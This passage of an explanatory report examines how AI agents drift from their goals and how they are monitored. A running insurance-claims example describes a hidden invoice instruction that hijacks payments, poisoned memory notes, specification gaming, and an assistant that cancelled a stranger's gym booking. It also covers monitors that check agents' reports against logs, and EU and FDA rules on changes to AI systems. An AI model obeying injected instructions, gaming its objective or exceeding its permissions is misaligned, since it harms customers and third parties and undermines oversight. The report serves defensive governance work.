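In the invoice example, the hidden line changes the claims agent's goal from deciding whether the claim is valid to paying it without a check. The backward trace leads to the invoice and the forward trace to the payment, so all the conditions hold. If the agent had instead skipped the check because the insurer had instructed it to "avoid delays for regular customers", the payment would be just as wrong, and the first and last conditions might well hold. But the case would not be a goal hijack under this rule, because the backward trace would end at instructions that the insurer wrote and trusts.

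ASI01 therefore depends on the cause of the behaviour, while ASI10, on the broader reading, does not. A hijack may also begin and end within a single run, as in the EchoLeak example, whereas an agent under ASI10 keeps departing from its function after the original trigger has gone. An incident can fall under both entries, and under others too. If the hidden line leads the agent to store a note that the garage's invoices need no checking, ASI06, the entry for corrupted memory, also applies.

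The Agent Incident Registry suggests that such overlaps are common. Of its 451 records that fall within the scope of the OWASP list, 350 carry more than one of the ten codes, with an average of 2.14 codes per record. Part of this overlap comes from the coding rules, which allow several codes per record. The registry's maintainers use the codes as a search index and warn against treating them as an estimate of real-world risk, so the figures don't measure how often agents go rogue.

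### The joint guidance of six agencies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, has a category for behaviour risks, the ways in which agents "may act unexpectedly, cause harm, or become exploitable". The category includes specification gaming, in which an agent finds a loophole in its objective, as well as deceptive behaviour, capabilities that the designers did not foresee, and manipulation by attackers. None of these has to develop over time, and the agencies do not define behavioural drift.

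They use "drift" three times, each time with a different meaning. They recommend auditing changes in identity and privileges for drift, which would cover a claims agent that kept the temporary access to customer policies it received during a storm. They also recommend monitoring outputs and behaviour for "emerging data drift", a phrase closer to older work on predictive models. Finally, they suggest detecting "goal drift" by comparing an agent's active objectives with an approved specification before the agent acts.

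The monitoring advice is more helpful than the vocabulary. The table lists the agencies' recommendations that bear most directly on changes in behaviour, and the main audience for each.

| Recommendation | Main readers | What it could mean for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor internal processes as well as inputs and outputs, including tool calls, memory and reasoning | Vendors and operators | Record which notes the agent read and what it searched for in the archive |
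| Compare active objectives with the approved specification before execution | Vendors and operators | Check that the agent is still deciding the claim before it orders a payment |
| Flag differences between stated intentions and observed behaviour | Vendors and operators | Raise an alert if the agent writes that it is checking a policy and orders a payment instead |
| Use several independent monitors to check agents' reports against system logs | Vendors and operators | Compare the agent's account of a payment with the payment system's own record |
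| Detect unusual patterns with rules or behavioural baselines, and trigger alerts or pauses | Vendors and operators | Pause payments after a sudden series of transfers to one garage |
| Restrict permissions automatically when unexpected behaviour emerges | Developers and vendors | Withdraw the power to pay but let the agent read and refer claims |
| Return the system to known-good behaviour through versioning and rollback | Developers and vendors | Restore the model version, instructions, tools and memory saved at approval |

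Monitoring internal processes would record a search of the email archive and the notes and documents that preceded it, which a count of tool calls leaves out. The agencies admit that such logs become very large and that much of their content is repetitive or badly structured. They recommend storage-efficient logging.

Checking an agent's reports against independent records is probably the most valuable measure when an agent has been compromised. If an attacker controls the claims agent, its own summary of the day's work is poor evidence. For the same reason, the agencies want agents to have no write access to logs and a person to review any request to delete them. If the organisation in the patching scenario had followed this advice, the insider's request would have needed a person's approval.

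LatticeFlow AI recommends a similar combination in its catalogue of controls. The behavioural baseline covers the agent's goal, its patterns of tool use and the properties that should never change, with alerts when the agent deviates from any of them. Checking a property such as "the agent never pays an invoice it has not opened" would reveal a departure that looked ordinary in the monthly totals, but only if someone had specified that property in advance.

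The agencies point out that degraded or unusual performance could indicate that an attacker has compromised the agent or one of its components. For example, a fall in the match rate might lead a security team to an intrusion that its filters had missed, even if the analysts first mistook the fall for an ordinary loss of accuracy.

The table divides the guidance by reader, which could cause trouble for an insurer that buys its agent from a supplier. The insurer is an operator, but the guidance addresses automatic restriction of permissions and rollback to developers and vendors. If the supplier has not built these functions, the insurer cannot add them during an incident. It would do better to ask about them before signing the contract. The agencies suggest that operators use the advice for developers in this way.

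The agencies present each measure as a recommended best practice and attach no penalty to ignoring it. This creates no legal duty, even though their conclusion calls governance, monitoring and human oversight "essential prerequisites" rather than optional safeguards. A contract between the insurer and its supplier could create one by including a measure from the table.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would restrict agents much more than any monitoring would. Ordering payments and reading letters to lawyers hardly fit that description, so an insurer that took the guidance literally might never deploy an agent that can do both.

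For further reading, the agencies list the UK Government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI and EN 304 223, a baseline security standard for AI from the European standards body ETSI. Sotiropoulos, who wrote the implementation guide for the UK code, describes it as now part of the ETSI standard. Being listed there does not make either text binding on the insurer.

### The same first response, different repairs

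The security view treats an attack, a design fault and a gradual change as one kind of event, which becomes a drawback once the emergency is over. Suppose the insurer finds that the claims agent has made eleven payments to one garage without opening the invoices. The insurer should withdraw the agent's power to pay, let it keep referring claims to people if that seems safe, and keep its logs. The security view works well at this stage because the insurer can take all these steps before it knows the cause.

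Suppose the investigators then find that a hidden line in an old invoice led the agent to store a note saying this garage needs no checks. They have to remove the note, look for other claims the note affected, and find out whether the same sender reached any other system. Rewriting the agent's instructions would not be enough. If the attacker also obtained credentials, the insurer must replace those too.

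They might instead find that the insurer has always instructed the agent to trust garages on an approved list, and that somebody added this garage to the list on Wednesday. The agent followed its instructions, so rolling it back to the version that passed the approval tests would leave the same fault in place. The insurer needs to change the instruction and add a test in which an approved garage sends a false invoice.

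A gradual change needs a different repair. The agent may have stored dozens of notes about honest invoices from this garage, none of them false or malicious, and opened the garage's invoices less and less often as the notes accumulated. Clearing the memory would probably help at first, but the notes would build up again, so the insurer would also need to limit what the agent may store or make the check compulsory.

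Velida lists four possible causes of drift: a model that changes between versions, a bug in the software that runs the agent's tool calls, a provider whose service starts returning manipulated answers, and an accidental edit to the instructions or tool definitions. In each case, the agent still answers questions and calls tools, so it appears to be working. Any of these causes could produce a jump in the number of tool calls, and his proposed alert would look the same for all of them.

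Rollback does not fit neatly under either containment or repair. It works only if the insurer has kept a version of the agent that behaved well and can restore every part that affects its behaviour. Restoring the original instructions alone may not be enough, and the provider may have retired the old model. If the hidden note entered the agent's memory before the last backup, restoring that backup would also restore the note.

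The first response should depend on the kind of request. The benchmark in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* distinguishes legitimate use, accidental or otherwise non-adversarial requests outside an agent's scope, deliberate repurposing of the agent, and explicit attacks. If a customer asks an insurer's claims agent for advice on a car loan, the request is outside the agent's scope, but the agent only needs to decline. If the insurer's monitor treated that request like a hidden instruction in an invoice and suspended payments, a few confused customers could delay everyone else's claims after a storm.

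The agencies suggest lowering an agent's level of trust when it behaves anomalously and expanding or reducing its autonomy as evidence comes in, so the insurer can respond with something milder than a shutdown. The right response depends more on the possible harm than on the cause. For example, the insurer would be justified in removing the agent's power to pay after eleven unexplained payments, but might be justified in removing only its search tool after a single unexplained search of the archive.

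For the repair, the agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method of looking for an incident's root causes across the whole system. For the approved list, investigators would look beyond the agent to the person who added the garage and the procedure that allowed it. They would need the agent as it was on Friday, so the insurer should save a copy before restoring anything. Clearing the memory to resume payments may delete the only note that shows which invoice started the problem.

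## Drift as departure from an assigned goal

An agent can stay within its permissions and still stop doing its assigned task. Suppose an insurer's agent is handling a claim for a burst pipe. It opens the plumber's invoice, notices a high call-out charge and looks up what other plumbers charge. Forty steps later, it has compared call-out charges across the region but still has not decided the claim. The insurer lets the agent open invoices and look up prices, so a security team would find no breach. The accuracy figures show no error either, because there is no decision to check. Under definitions of drift based on the agent's objective, this is goal drift, a growing departure from the objective the insurer gave it.

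### Why the objective makes a good standard

An objective helps reviewers judge cases that nobody foresaw, such as the claims agent's searches of the email archive. A reviewer who knows the objective can ask whether a search helped to decide the claim, as looking for an earlier payment of the same invoice would, unlike reading a customer's letters about a divorce. A written rule could also separate these cases, but only if somebody had anticipated them.

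The objective is also available from the first step of the first run. A reviewer can compare step 40 of a run with the request that started it, without the older records needed to compare behaviour in June with behaviour in January. The agent can also change its methods without drifting from its goal. If it finds a shorter route to the right decision, its tool calls will look unusual compared with past runs, but it is still pursuing the assigned goal.

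The drawback is that someone has to judge what each step is for. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether looking up a fifth plumber's price is thorough or a digression, even if they agree that looking up one other price is thorough and looking up forty is a digression.

### What Australia requires of its agencies

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency names goal drift in an addendum on agents to the government's AI technical standard. Under criterion AGT.8.1, agencies "must" continuously monitor individual agents and how they interact with their environment, and keep testing and monitoring the system as a whole. The criterion lists 13 things that this "may include", one of which is monitoring for goal drift and making sure that behaviour stays consistent with set goals and pre-defined objectives.

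An agency that did not monitor an agent after release would clearly fail this criterion. But an agency that monitored permissions, memory and failed tool calls, without comparing the agent's behaviour with its objective, could argue that it had complied, because goal drift appears only among the optional examples. An auditor might cite the addendum's introduction, in which the Digital Transformation Agency says monitoring should detect drift so that behaviour "remains aligned with defined objectives". This is a good argument about the criterion's purpose, but it does not make the example mandatory, and the introduction also describes the material as best-practice guidance.

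The addendum does not define goal drift, set a threshold for it or provide a way to measure it. It treats goal drift as separate from breaking rules, because another item on the list covers whether an agent follows its constraints and stays within its permitted scope, such as a ban on deleting emails, audit logs or datasets.

Under the weaker criterion AGT.8.2, agencies "should" set up a control tower, a central layer from which staff can see which agents are running, what they cost and whether they comply with regulations. It may include real-time data, audit trails and automated responses to incidents. It may also ensure that each agent uses the best available model for its performance and cost, although switching models could change how the agent behaves. An agency with two or three agents could reasonably decide it does not need a control tower.

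The addendum applies only to government agencies, so it does not bind a private insurer.

### Singapore's framework

*Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives guidance to any organisation that deploys agents. IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the announcement of the first version by the digital ministry (MDDI), describes the framework as guidance that recommends measures, so it creates no duty to monitor.

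IMDA's passage on monitoring is more practical than the Australian one. It advises organisations to decide first what they want logs for, such as stopping a run in real time or finding a fault afterwards, and to prioritise high-risk actions such as payments. It describes three kinds of alert. Fixed thresholds catch events such as attempted unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls, statistical methods pick out unusual runs, and other agents can watch for inconsistencies. Each kind of alert should have its own response. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may require halting the agent until a person has looked at it.

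None of these alerts has to refer to the agent's objective. The agent that compared plumbers would probably trigger a threshold on repeated tool calls, but so would an agent properly checking a claim with forty invoices. IMDA uses the word "drift" only once in this passage, without defining it, when it recommends continued testing to make sure that "model drift" or changes in the environment have not affected the system.

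Elsewhere in the framework, IMDA's list of risk sources includes plans that cannot achieve the task, contradict the user's intent or drift from an earlier plan. However, an agent can depart from a plan while still pursuing its goal. If the claims agent planned to ask a garage for an invoice and then found it in the file, it would be right to drop the request.

For planning, IMDA suggests prompting the agent to check its plan against the user's instructions, summarise its understanding, and ask for clarification before going ahead. It also suggests logging the plan for the user to verify. These measures can prevent a misunderstanding at the start, but they are less useful when the agent is 40 steps into a task. IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so an agent's statement that it is still pursuing its assigned goal is only weak evidence that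 it is.

In one of the framework's case studies, the system does check work against the request. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires. A second model judges whether each answer addresses the question and agrees with the evidence, and a set of similarity measures provides another check. If an answer has not passed both checks after three attempts, the system ends the run. Checking answers against the request is easier for a questionnaire than for a claim, because each question is short and has one answer to compare with it.

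When several agents work together, the organisation can get a result it did not want even if each agent keeps to its assigned goal. IMDA gives the example of a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly and a revenue agent that blocks refunds above a certain sum. Neither agent has drifted from its assigned goal. The fault is in the goals, so the Australian addendum lists conflicts between agents as a separate thing to monitor.

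### Drift as the loss of every acceptable run

*A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, an August 2026 preprint by researchers at the French company Assystem, turns the goal view into a formal definition. There is usually more than one good way to do a task, so the researchers compare a run with a set of reference runs, each of which carries out the task faithfully. Write x_i for what the agent reads and changes at step i, and g_i for the same step of a reference run. Drift begins at step d if two conditions hold:

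- For some reference run, x_i ≡ g_i at every step i < d.
- For every reference run, x_i ≢ g_i at some step i ≥ d.

The sign ≡ means the steps are equivalent. For instance, the order of independent lookups does not matter, and neither does the choice of tool if the final result is the same.

Suppose there are only two faithful ways to pay the burst-pipe claim, one where the agent looks up the policy first and one where it opens the invoice first.

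| Step | Reference run A | Reference run B | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the claim | Read the claim | Read the claim |
| 2 | Look up the policy | Open the invoice | Look up the policy |
| 3 | Open the invoice | Look up the policy | Search the archive for old complaints |
| 4 | Pay the claim | Pay the claim | Pay the claim |
| 5 | Write to the customer | Write to the customer | Write to the customer |

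The agent matches run A for the first two steps but matches neither run at step 3, so step 3 is the onset. Steps 4 and 5 are identical to the reference steps, and the payment may be correct, but the agent has paid without opening the invoice. Anyone who looked only at the end of the run would see nothing wrong. The researchers note that an agent may return to the task for a while after the onset and then leave it again.

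Taken literally, the two conditions also hold for d = 1, because no step comes before it and the mismatch at step 3 comes after it. The onset therefore has to be the latest step that satisfies both.

The definition is also broader than the researchers' description of drift as the moment an agent begins to lose sight of its goal. They count a task as complete when the run matches a reference run, so every failed run must contain a point where drift began. If the claims agent followed run A but typed £540 instead of £450, it would have drifted at step 4, although most people would call that a slip.

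The definition is precise only once somebody has chosen the reference runs. If the insurer considers searching the archive a sensible extra check, it will include runs that do this, and the search alone will not count as drift. The reference runs must also cover every harmless variation, which may be possible for a five-step claim but is hardly possible for one with dozens of letters.

### Testing recovery after an injected instruction

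The researchers built a recovery system around Granite 3.3, a small language model they trained for the purpose. They did not use a list of reference runs to find drift. The system starts at the suspected onset of drift and works backwards, judging whether each step fits the task and listing anything the agent changed. It stops after several acceptable steps in a row. If the agent only read data, the system returns it to the step before the drift. If the agent made a change, such as sending a payment, a person takes over.

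The researchers assume for this system that every step after the onset of drift is off-task. If an agent left the task, returned and left again, the backward search might stop at the on-task steps between the two departures and miss the earlier one.

They tested the system on 40 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated applications such as email, music and payments. They made the agent drift by inserting a malicious instruction to do a different task. In some tests the instruction appeared once. In others it stayed in the environment, like a hidden line in an invoice, so the recovery system also had to warn the agent to ignore it. The table shows the share of task goals the agents completed.

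| Condition | GPT-4o, single instruction | GPT-4o, persistent instruction | GPT-4o-mini, persistent instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction inserted | 35.3% | 42.5% | 20.0% |
| Instruction inserted, no recovery | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Recovery by trained Granite | 27.5% | 35.0% | 7.5% |
| Recovery by the agent's own model | 32.5% | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Granite recovered much of the lost performance when the agent was GPT-4o. It recovered less with GPT-4o-mini, because that weaker agent often failed to use the warning. Untrained Granite recovered nothing in the single-instruction tests. Small differences in the table mean little, because GPT-4o's undisturbed score was 35.3% in one comparison and 42.5% in the other. Some recovery scores were above the undisturbed level, which the researchers attribute to the variance of a 40-task test.

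The results are evidence about repair more than detection, because the researchers supplied the suspected onset of drift. Every drift came from an inserted instruction, so the test does not show how the system would handle an agent that gradually became preoccupied with plumbers' prices. The end-to-end tests also did not include drift in which the agent had changed something. That kind would matter most to an insurer whose agent makes payments.

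### Specification gaming and the gym booking

An agent can defeat its user's purpose without changing its behaviour. Suppose the insurer tells the claims agent to deal with as many claims as possible within a day, and a referral counts as dealing with a claim. From the first day, the agent refers every claim with more than one invoice, so it meets the target but leaves the hard work to staff. This is specification gaming, in which an agent meets the literal terms of an objective but defeats its purpose. Comparing the agent's behaviour in June with its behaviour in January would not reveal the problem, because the agent has done the same thing since it started.

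An incident in Melbourne, Australia, is a useful test of the distinction. A man asked his AI assistant to book a popular gym class, and the assistant found a flaw that let it book classes months beyond the normal limit. He was also fourth on a waiting list and asked whether the assistant could move him to the top. It reported that it had cancelled the first person's place, which moved him up to third. When he told it to undo this, it could not. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the booking software checked whether users had the right to book or join a list for someone else, but not whether they had the right to cancel for someone else.

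The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed the case on August 11 as an example of goal misalignment and unintended behaviour, and warned of specification gaming. It did not call the incident drift, which seems right because nothing in the reports suggests the assistant would have acted differently a month earlier.

Accounts differ on the order of events, which partly determines whether the case is specification gaming at all. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the request came before the cancellation, while The Next Web reports the reverse. In a story by the Australian broadcaster ABC, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), the assistant describes the cancellation as part of testing what it could do. If the request came first, the assistant found a bad way to fulfil it. Otherwise, it went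 beyond anything the user had asked for, which is closer to the overextended sub-goals that the Assystem researchers count as drift.

There is too little evidence to settle this. A1.ro's *Un agent AI a spart sistemul unei săli de sport*, a Romanian summary of the BBC's report, dates the incident to April 2026. It relies on the user's account and notes that he has since deleted his blog post about the incident without explaining why.

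The formal definition also gives an odd result here. The security researcher Florian Roth, whom The Next Web cites, objected that no legitimate feature allowed what the user had asked for. If he is right, no run can faithfully move the user to the top, so the set of reference runs is empty and the first condition can never hold. Under the definition there would then be no drift, however many people the assistant removed. To avoid this, one has to count telling the user that it cannot be done as a faithful way to carry out the task. Drift would then begin at the cancellation, but cancelling somebody's place would count as drift even if the assistant had done it at its first step.

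### Vague goals and goals that change

The goal view works best for precise requests, such as "decide whether this policy covers this invoice". Many real objectives are vaguer. IMDA describes a trial by Google and Singapore's government in which an agent helped people apply for social assistance and often entered personal details that the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant, or assumed that it had to include everything it had received. Such an agent is still pursuing the goal as it understands it, and nobody can say that it has departed from the goal until someone decides how much information a good application contains.

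Clearer instructions help. The Next Web reports that after the gym incident, the journalist Graham Barlow began adding a line to his requests that tells an agent to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. An insurer could add a similar line, but some vagueness will remain because it uses an agent partly to avoid specifying every step.

Even a clear goal can leave room for behaviour to change. Suppose experienced staff would accept either payment or referral for a borderline claim. If the agent pays most such claims in January and refers most of them in June, each run can still match a faithful reference run. None of the runs would then count as drift under the formal definition, even though customers wait much longer in June. The analysts' monthly figures would show the change, which is a good reason to keep them.

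Goals can also rightly change during a run. A customer who claimed for a burst pipe may write that the water has now reached the kitchen, or may withdraw the claim. A manager may order a fraud check before any payment. In each case the agent should adapt, but a monitor that checks its actions only against the original request would wrongly report drift.

The monitor therefore needs an up-to-date objective and a record of who changed it. The customer may correct the facts of the claim and the manager may add a check, but text in a garage's invoice may not do either. If the monitor accepted whatever goal the agent currently reported, it would miss a goal hijack.

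## Planned updates and unapproved changes

A record of who changed the claims agent's objective helps a monitor tell a legitimate new goal from a hijacked one. The insurer can also record who changed the agent's model, instructions, tools and permissions, and use these records to define drift. On this change-control view, the agent has drifted if it differs from the version the insurer assessed and nobody approved the difference.

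### Why approval matters more than size

A planned update can change behaviour far more than drift does. Suppose the claims manager decides that the agent should refer every claim above £500. She has the new instruction tested, records the decision and releases it, and referrals triple overnight. In the same month, a few notes in memory lead the agent to stop opening one garage's invoices, which affects a handful of payments. An alarm based on the size of the change would detect the rise in referrals but probably miss the unopened invoices. The insurer's record of changes would explain the referrals but contain nothing about the invoices.

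The view also fits the basis for approval, because the insurer approved a particular agent on the strength of particular tests. If somebody alters the agent and repeats the tests, the approval still rests on evidence. When the agent changes without being tested, the approval covers only the earlier version, even if the new one is better.

Reviewers can usually agree on whether a change was approved, because they only need to check the record for an entry with a name and a date. The person named can also explain the change and answer for it.

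Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, treats the matter as a question of identity over time, or whether a system is still the same system after it changes. He describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak of respiratory disease, the provider retrains it on new data for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, but clinicians notice that the explanations have become nearly tautological and useless for talking to patients' families. Many of them want a full reassessment, while the provider insists that it is still the same system.

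Measuring accuracy cannot settle that dispute. Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same if it keeps its function, the requirements for functioning well, and the degree to which it meets them. By this test, the hospital's system has probably become a new one, unless the provider determined the changes in advance and the system still meets its requirements as well overall as it did before. Taken literally, the test would also count a system as new if its accuracy had merely improved, so it relies heavily on the exception for changes determined in advance.

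### Configuration control and major updates

Security engineers controlled changes this way long before AI agents. Under control CM-3 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, an organisation decides which types of change to control, reviews each proposal for its effects on security and privacy, approves or rejects it, and keeps a record. Other controls call for documenting a baseline configuration and for analysing a change's impact before making it. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, but it is voluntary for a private insurer.

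For the claims agent, the baseline would list the model version, the instructions, the tools with their descriptions, and the permissions. The insurer can decide whether to list the notes in memory as well. If it includes them, somebody has to approve every note, which removes much of the benefit of having a memory. If it leaves them out, the notes can change the agent's behaviour without any entry in the record.

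NIST has proposed to adapt the catalogue to AI through overlays, which select and adjust controls for one kind of system. Its August 2025 concept paper named five uses of AI, two of which are single agents and groups of agents working together. NIST is still preparing the overlays, so the insurer has to decide for itself what belongs in an agent's baseline.

Under the ETSI baseline standard, EN 304 223, developers are to treat a major update to an AI system as a new version of a model and repeat the security testing and evaluation. The standard also encourages them to help operators prepare for model changes, for instance through preview access and versioned interfaces, and it covers monitoring for unexpected behaviour in separate provisions. The retesting rule is sensible, but it depends on somebody recognising that an update is major. A supplier could regard a revised safety filter as minor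 even though it doubles the number of claims that the insurer's agent refers.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act turns the change-control view into law for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 3(23), which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, defines a "substantial modification" as a change after market entry that meets two conditions:

- The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements.
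- It affects the system's compliance with those requirements, or it modifies the intended purpose for which the provider had the system assessed.

The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses it. An insurer that builds an agent for its own staff on a rented model is both provider and deployer.

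The agent that pays claims for burst pipes is probably not high-risk, because Annex III of the Act doesn't list property claims. The only insurance uses it lists are risk assessment and pricing of individuals for life and health insurance. Suppose the insurer also has an underwriting agent that reads applications for life insurance in the EU and proposes a premium. That agent would be on the list.

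If the insurer substantially modifies the underwriting agent, Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, even if the agent stays with the same users. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page lists changes of operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects the modification does not affect.

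The definition in Article 3(23) does not mention the size of a change. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a model that recommended urgent care in 29.0% of cases before fine-tuning (a round of further training) and in 10.8% afterwards. The paper treats this as evidence relevant to the article, but notes that whether a new assessment is needed is a legal question. Skipping one would be hard to justify after such a large fall in a safety-relevant recommendation, but it is much less clear whether smaller changes would require one.

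Schnurr illustrates the difficulty with a system that ranks applicants for entry-level retail jobs. If the retailer starts using it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the modification is likely to be substantial. The table gives his harder variants of this example.

| Change to the recruitment system | Why it is hard to classify |
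|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for all its job openings | The purpose is still recruitment, but the system affects more people |
| The retailer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications | The data are of the same kind, but performance may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's own settings | There is no new code or data, but the risks may change |
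| The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version | The answer depends on what the initial assessment anticipated |

A working group of businesses that adopted the EU AI Act's rules early complains in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that the definition is "vaguely described" and leaves organisations uncertain. Schnurr suggests that regulators publish criteria, a typology of changes, and lists of examples that do and do not meet the definition, as European authorities already do for medical software. His typology would include changes to the model, to tools and instructions, to safeguards, and to human oversight.

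He also notices that providers can choose strategically how wide a range of changes to cover in their initial assessment, and the wider the range, the fewer changes will count as unforeseen. This is a weak point of the view, because if the insurer's assessment covered "improvements to the model and its instructions", almost nothing would be a substantial modification, even though nobody had examined any particular improvement.

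### Changes determined in advance

Some systems are meant to change while in use, and reassessing them after every change would make them impossible to run. Article 43(4), quoted in full in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, therefore makes an exception for high-risk systems that "continue to learn". A change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. In Recital 128, such learning means automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

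The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed version of this idea for medical devices. Under a 2022 amendment to US device law, it can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each. According to the FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, a plan should contain three things:

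- A description of the specific modifications that the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their acceptance criteria, and the way updates reach users.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and in combination, and of how the manufacturer will limit the risks.

A plan for software that detects lung nodules might allow retraining on scans from newer machines, provided the software still finds at least as many nodules in a fixed set of test scans as before. Using the software to detect fractures would fall outside the plan because that is a different intended use. Retraining it without running the tests would also fall outside the plan, even though the plan allows retraining. Both changes would fall under the ordinary rules, and the manufacturer may need to make a new submission.

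The FDA's approach calls for more precision than the wording of Article 43(4), under which a provider could try to use a loose description. A plan to "improve performance over time" would give the FDA's reviewers no specific modification to assess. The comparison is limited because the plans are for medical devices and the guidance is not binding, but an insurer could still borrow the format. It could state in advance that it will update the underwriting agent's mortality tables every January, rerun a thousand old applications, and hold back the release if proposed premiums for any age group change by more than the new tables can explain.

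*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) takes a similar approach with agents that revise themselves while processing credit applications. The model stays frozen, and the agent may alter only the harness, the software around the model. Its edits must come from a fixed set, which the provider can describe in its documentation to fit Article 43(4). A gate tests each edit before admitting it. The design has no mechanism for monitoring bias, and the benchmark included no protected characteristics with which to test for it. The paper acknowledges this gap, which is serious for a system that decides who gets credit.

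Even with a fixed set of permitted edits, ten edits in a row could each pass on their own and together produce an agent that nobody has assessed. The FDA's requirement to consider modifications in combination is valuable because it addresses this risk.

Banks in the United States have no equivalent rule. According to the same paper, the interagency guidance of April 17, 2026, which replaced the older framework for managing model risk, excludes generative and agentic AI. The agencies have announced a request for information on the subject.

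### Logs and monitoring under the Act

An initial assessment and a rule about modifications would not be enough without checks in between. Four articles of the Act are relevant to such checks, though none mentions drift.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically records events over its lifetime, including those relevant to identifying risks or a substantial modification |
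| 15 | Provider | In systems that keep learning, eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and address any such feedback loops |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor operation according to the instructions for use, pass relevant information to the provider, and suspend use and notify the authorities if there is reason to suspect a risk |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime to check that it still complies |

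Article 12 is the most interesting for agents because its drafters evidently thought that logs of a system's behaviour might reveal a substantial modification. A company that modified its systems only through formal releases would not need logs to find out about one.

Article 15 applies well to the underwriting agent's memory. Suppose the agent notes that applicants from one town tend to understate their weight, proposes higher premiums for them, and later rereads those proposals and treats them as confirmation. The insurer would have to design the agent to make this unlikely, for example by preventing it from reading its past proposals.

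The division of labour under Articles 26 and 72 is reasonable, because a provider sees many customers and a deployer sees its own cases. But deployers need to keep automatically generated logs for only six months. If the agent's proposals shift slowly over two years, an insurer that deletes its logs after six months will have little to compare the latest proposals with. The insurer would be wise to keep the runs from the original assessment for as long as it uses the agent.

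### When the rules apply, and to which agents

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as life insurance, recruitment and credit. The date is August 2, 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Articles 12, 15 and 26 are in the postponed part of the Act. Articles 43 and 72 are not, but they concern only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is also postponed.

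The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance, including a template, on the monitoring plan that Article 72 requires. Providers of Annex III systems would then have three months to use it before their obligations begin.

If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only once the company significantly changes the system's design. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless. An underwriting agent that starts work in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Its memory might grow and its behaviour drift during that time, but accumulated notes are hard to call a change of design. The insurer would also have a reason to delay planned updates that would bring the agent under the Act.

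There is little official guidance on agents. The European Commission's online help entry *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions of AI systems and models cover agents, which are not a separate legal category. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". The Omnibus mentions agentic AI by name only in a list of codes for the bodies that carry out assessments.

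The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that deployers can take on a provider's obligations by substantially modifying a system, but leave the details of that rule to separate guidelines now in preparation. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft also covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions, if those actions serve a high-risk purpose.

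An agent may also move into a high-risk use without anyone directing it there. Schnurr describes a hypothetical general office assistant that has access to a company's systems and contributes to a high-risk activity, although no one deployed it for that. The Act defines a system's purpose by what its provider intends or what someone later changes it to, and Schnurr finds the Act poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour.

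### A supplier changes the model

The change-control view depends on somebody in the organisation knowing about the change. An insurer that rents its model may not know when the supplier revises it. The insurer's record would then describe the agent as it was before the revision, but would still look correct to staff.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to the problem in 2023, when they gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same questions. Besides the fall in code that ran without editing, they found that accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones dropped from 84% to 51%. An earlier version of their paper reported a larger fall, from 97.6% to 2.4%, on a test made up entirely of primes.

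Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study confused behaviour with capability. On their analysis, neither version was testing whether numbers were prime. The March version nearly always answered that they were, and the June version nearly always answered that they were not. Because the test contained only primes, the March version looked accurate and the June version looked much worse. The coding results had a similar explanation. The June version tended to wrap its programs in formatting marks, and the test counted the wrapped programs as failures without checking whether the code inside was correct.

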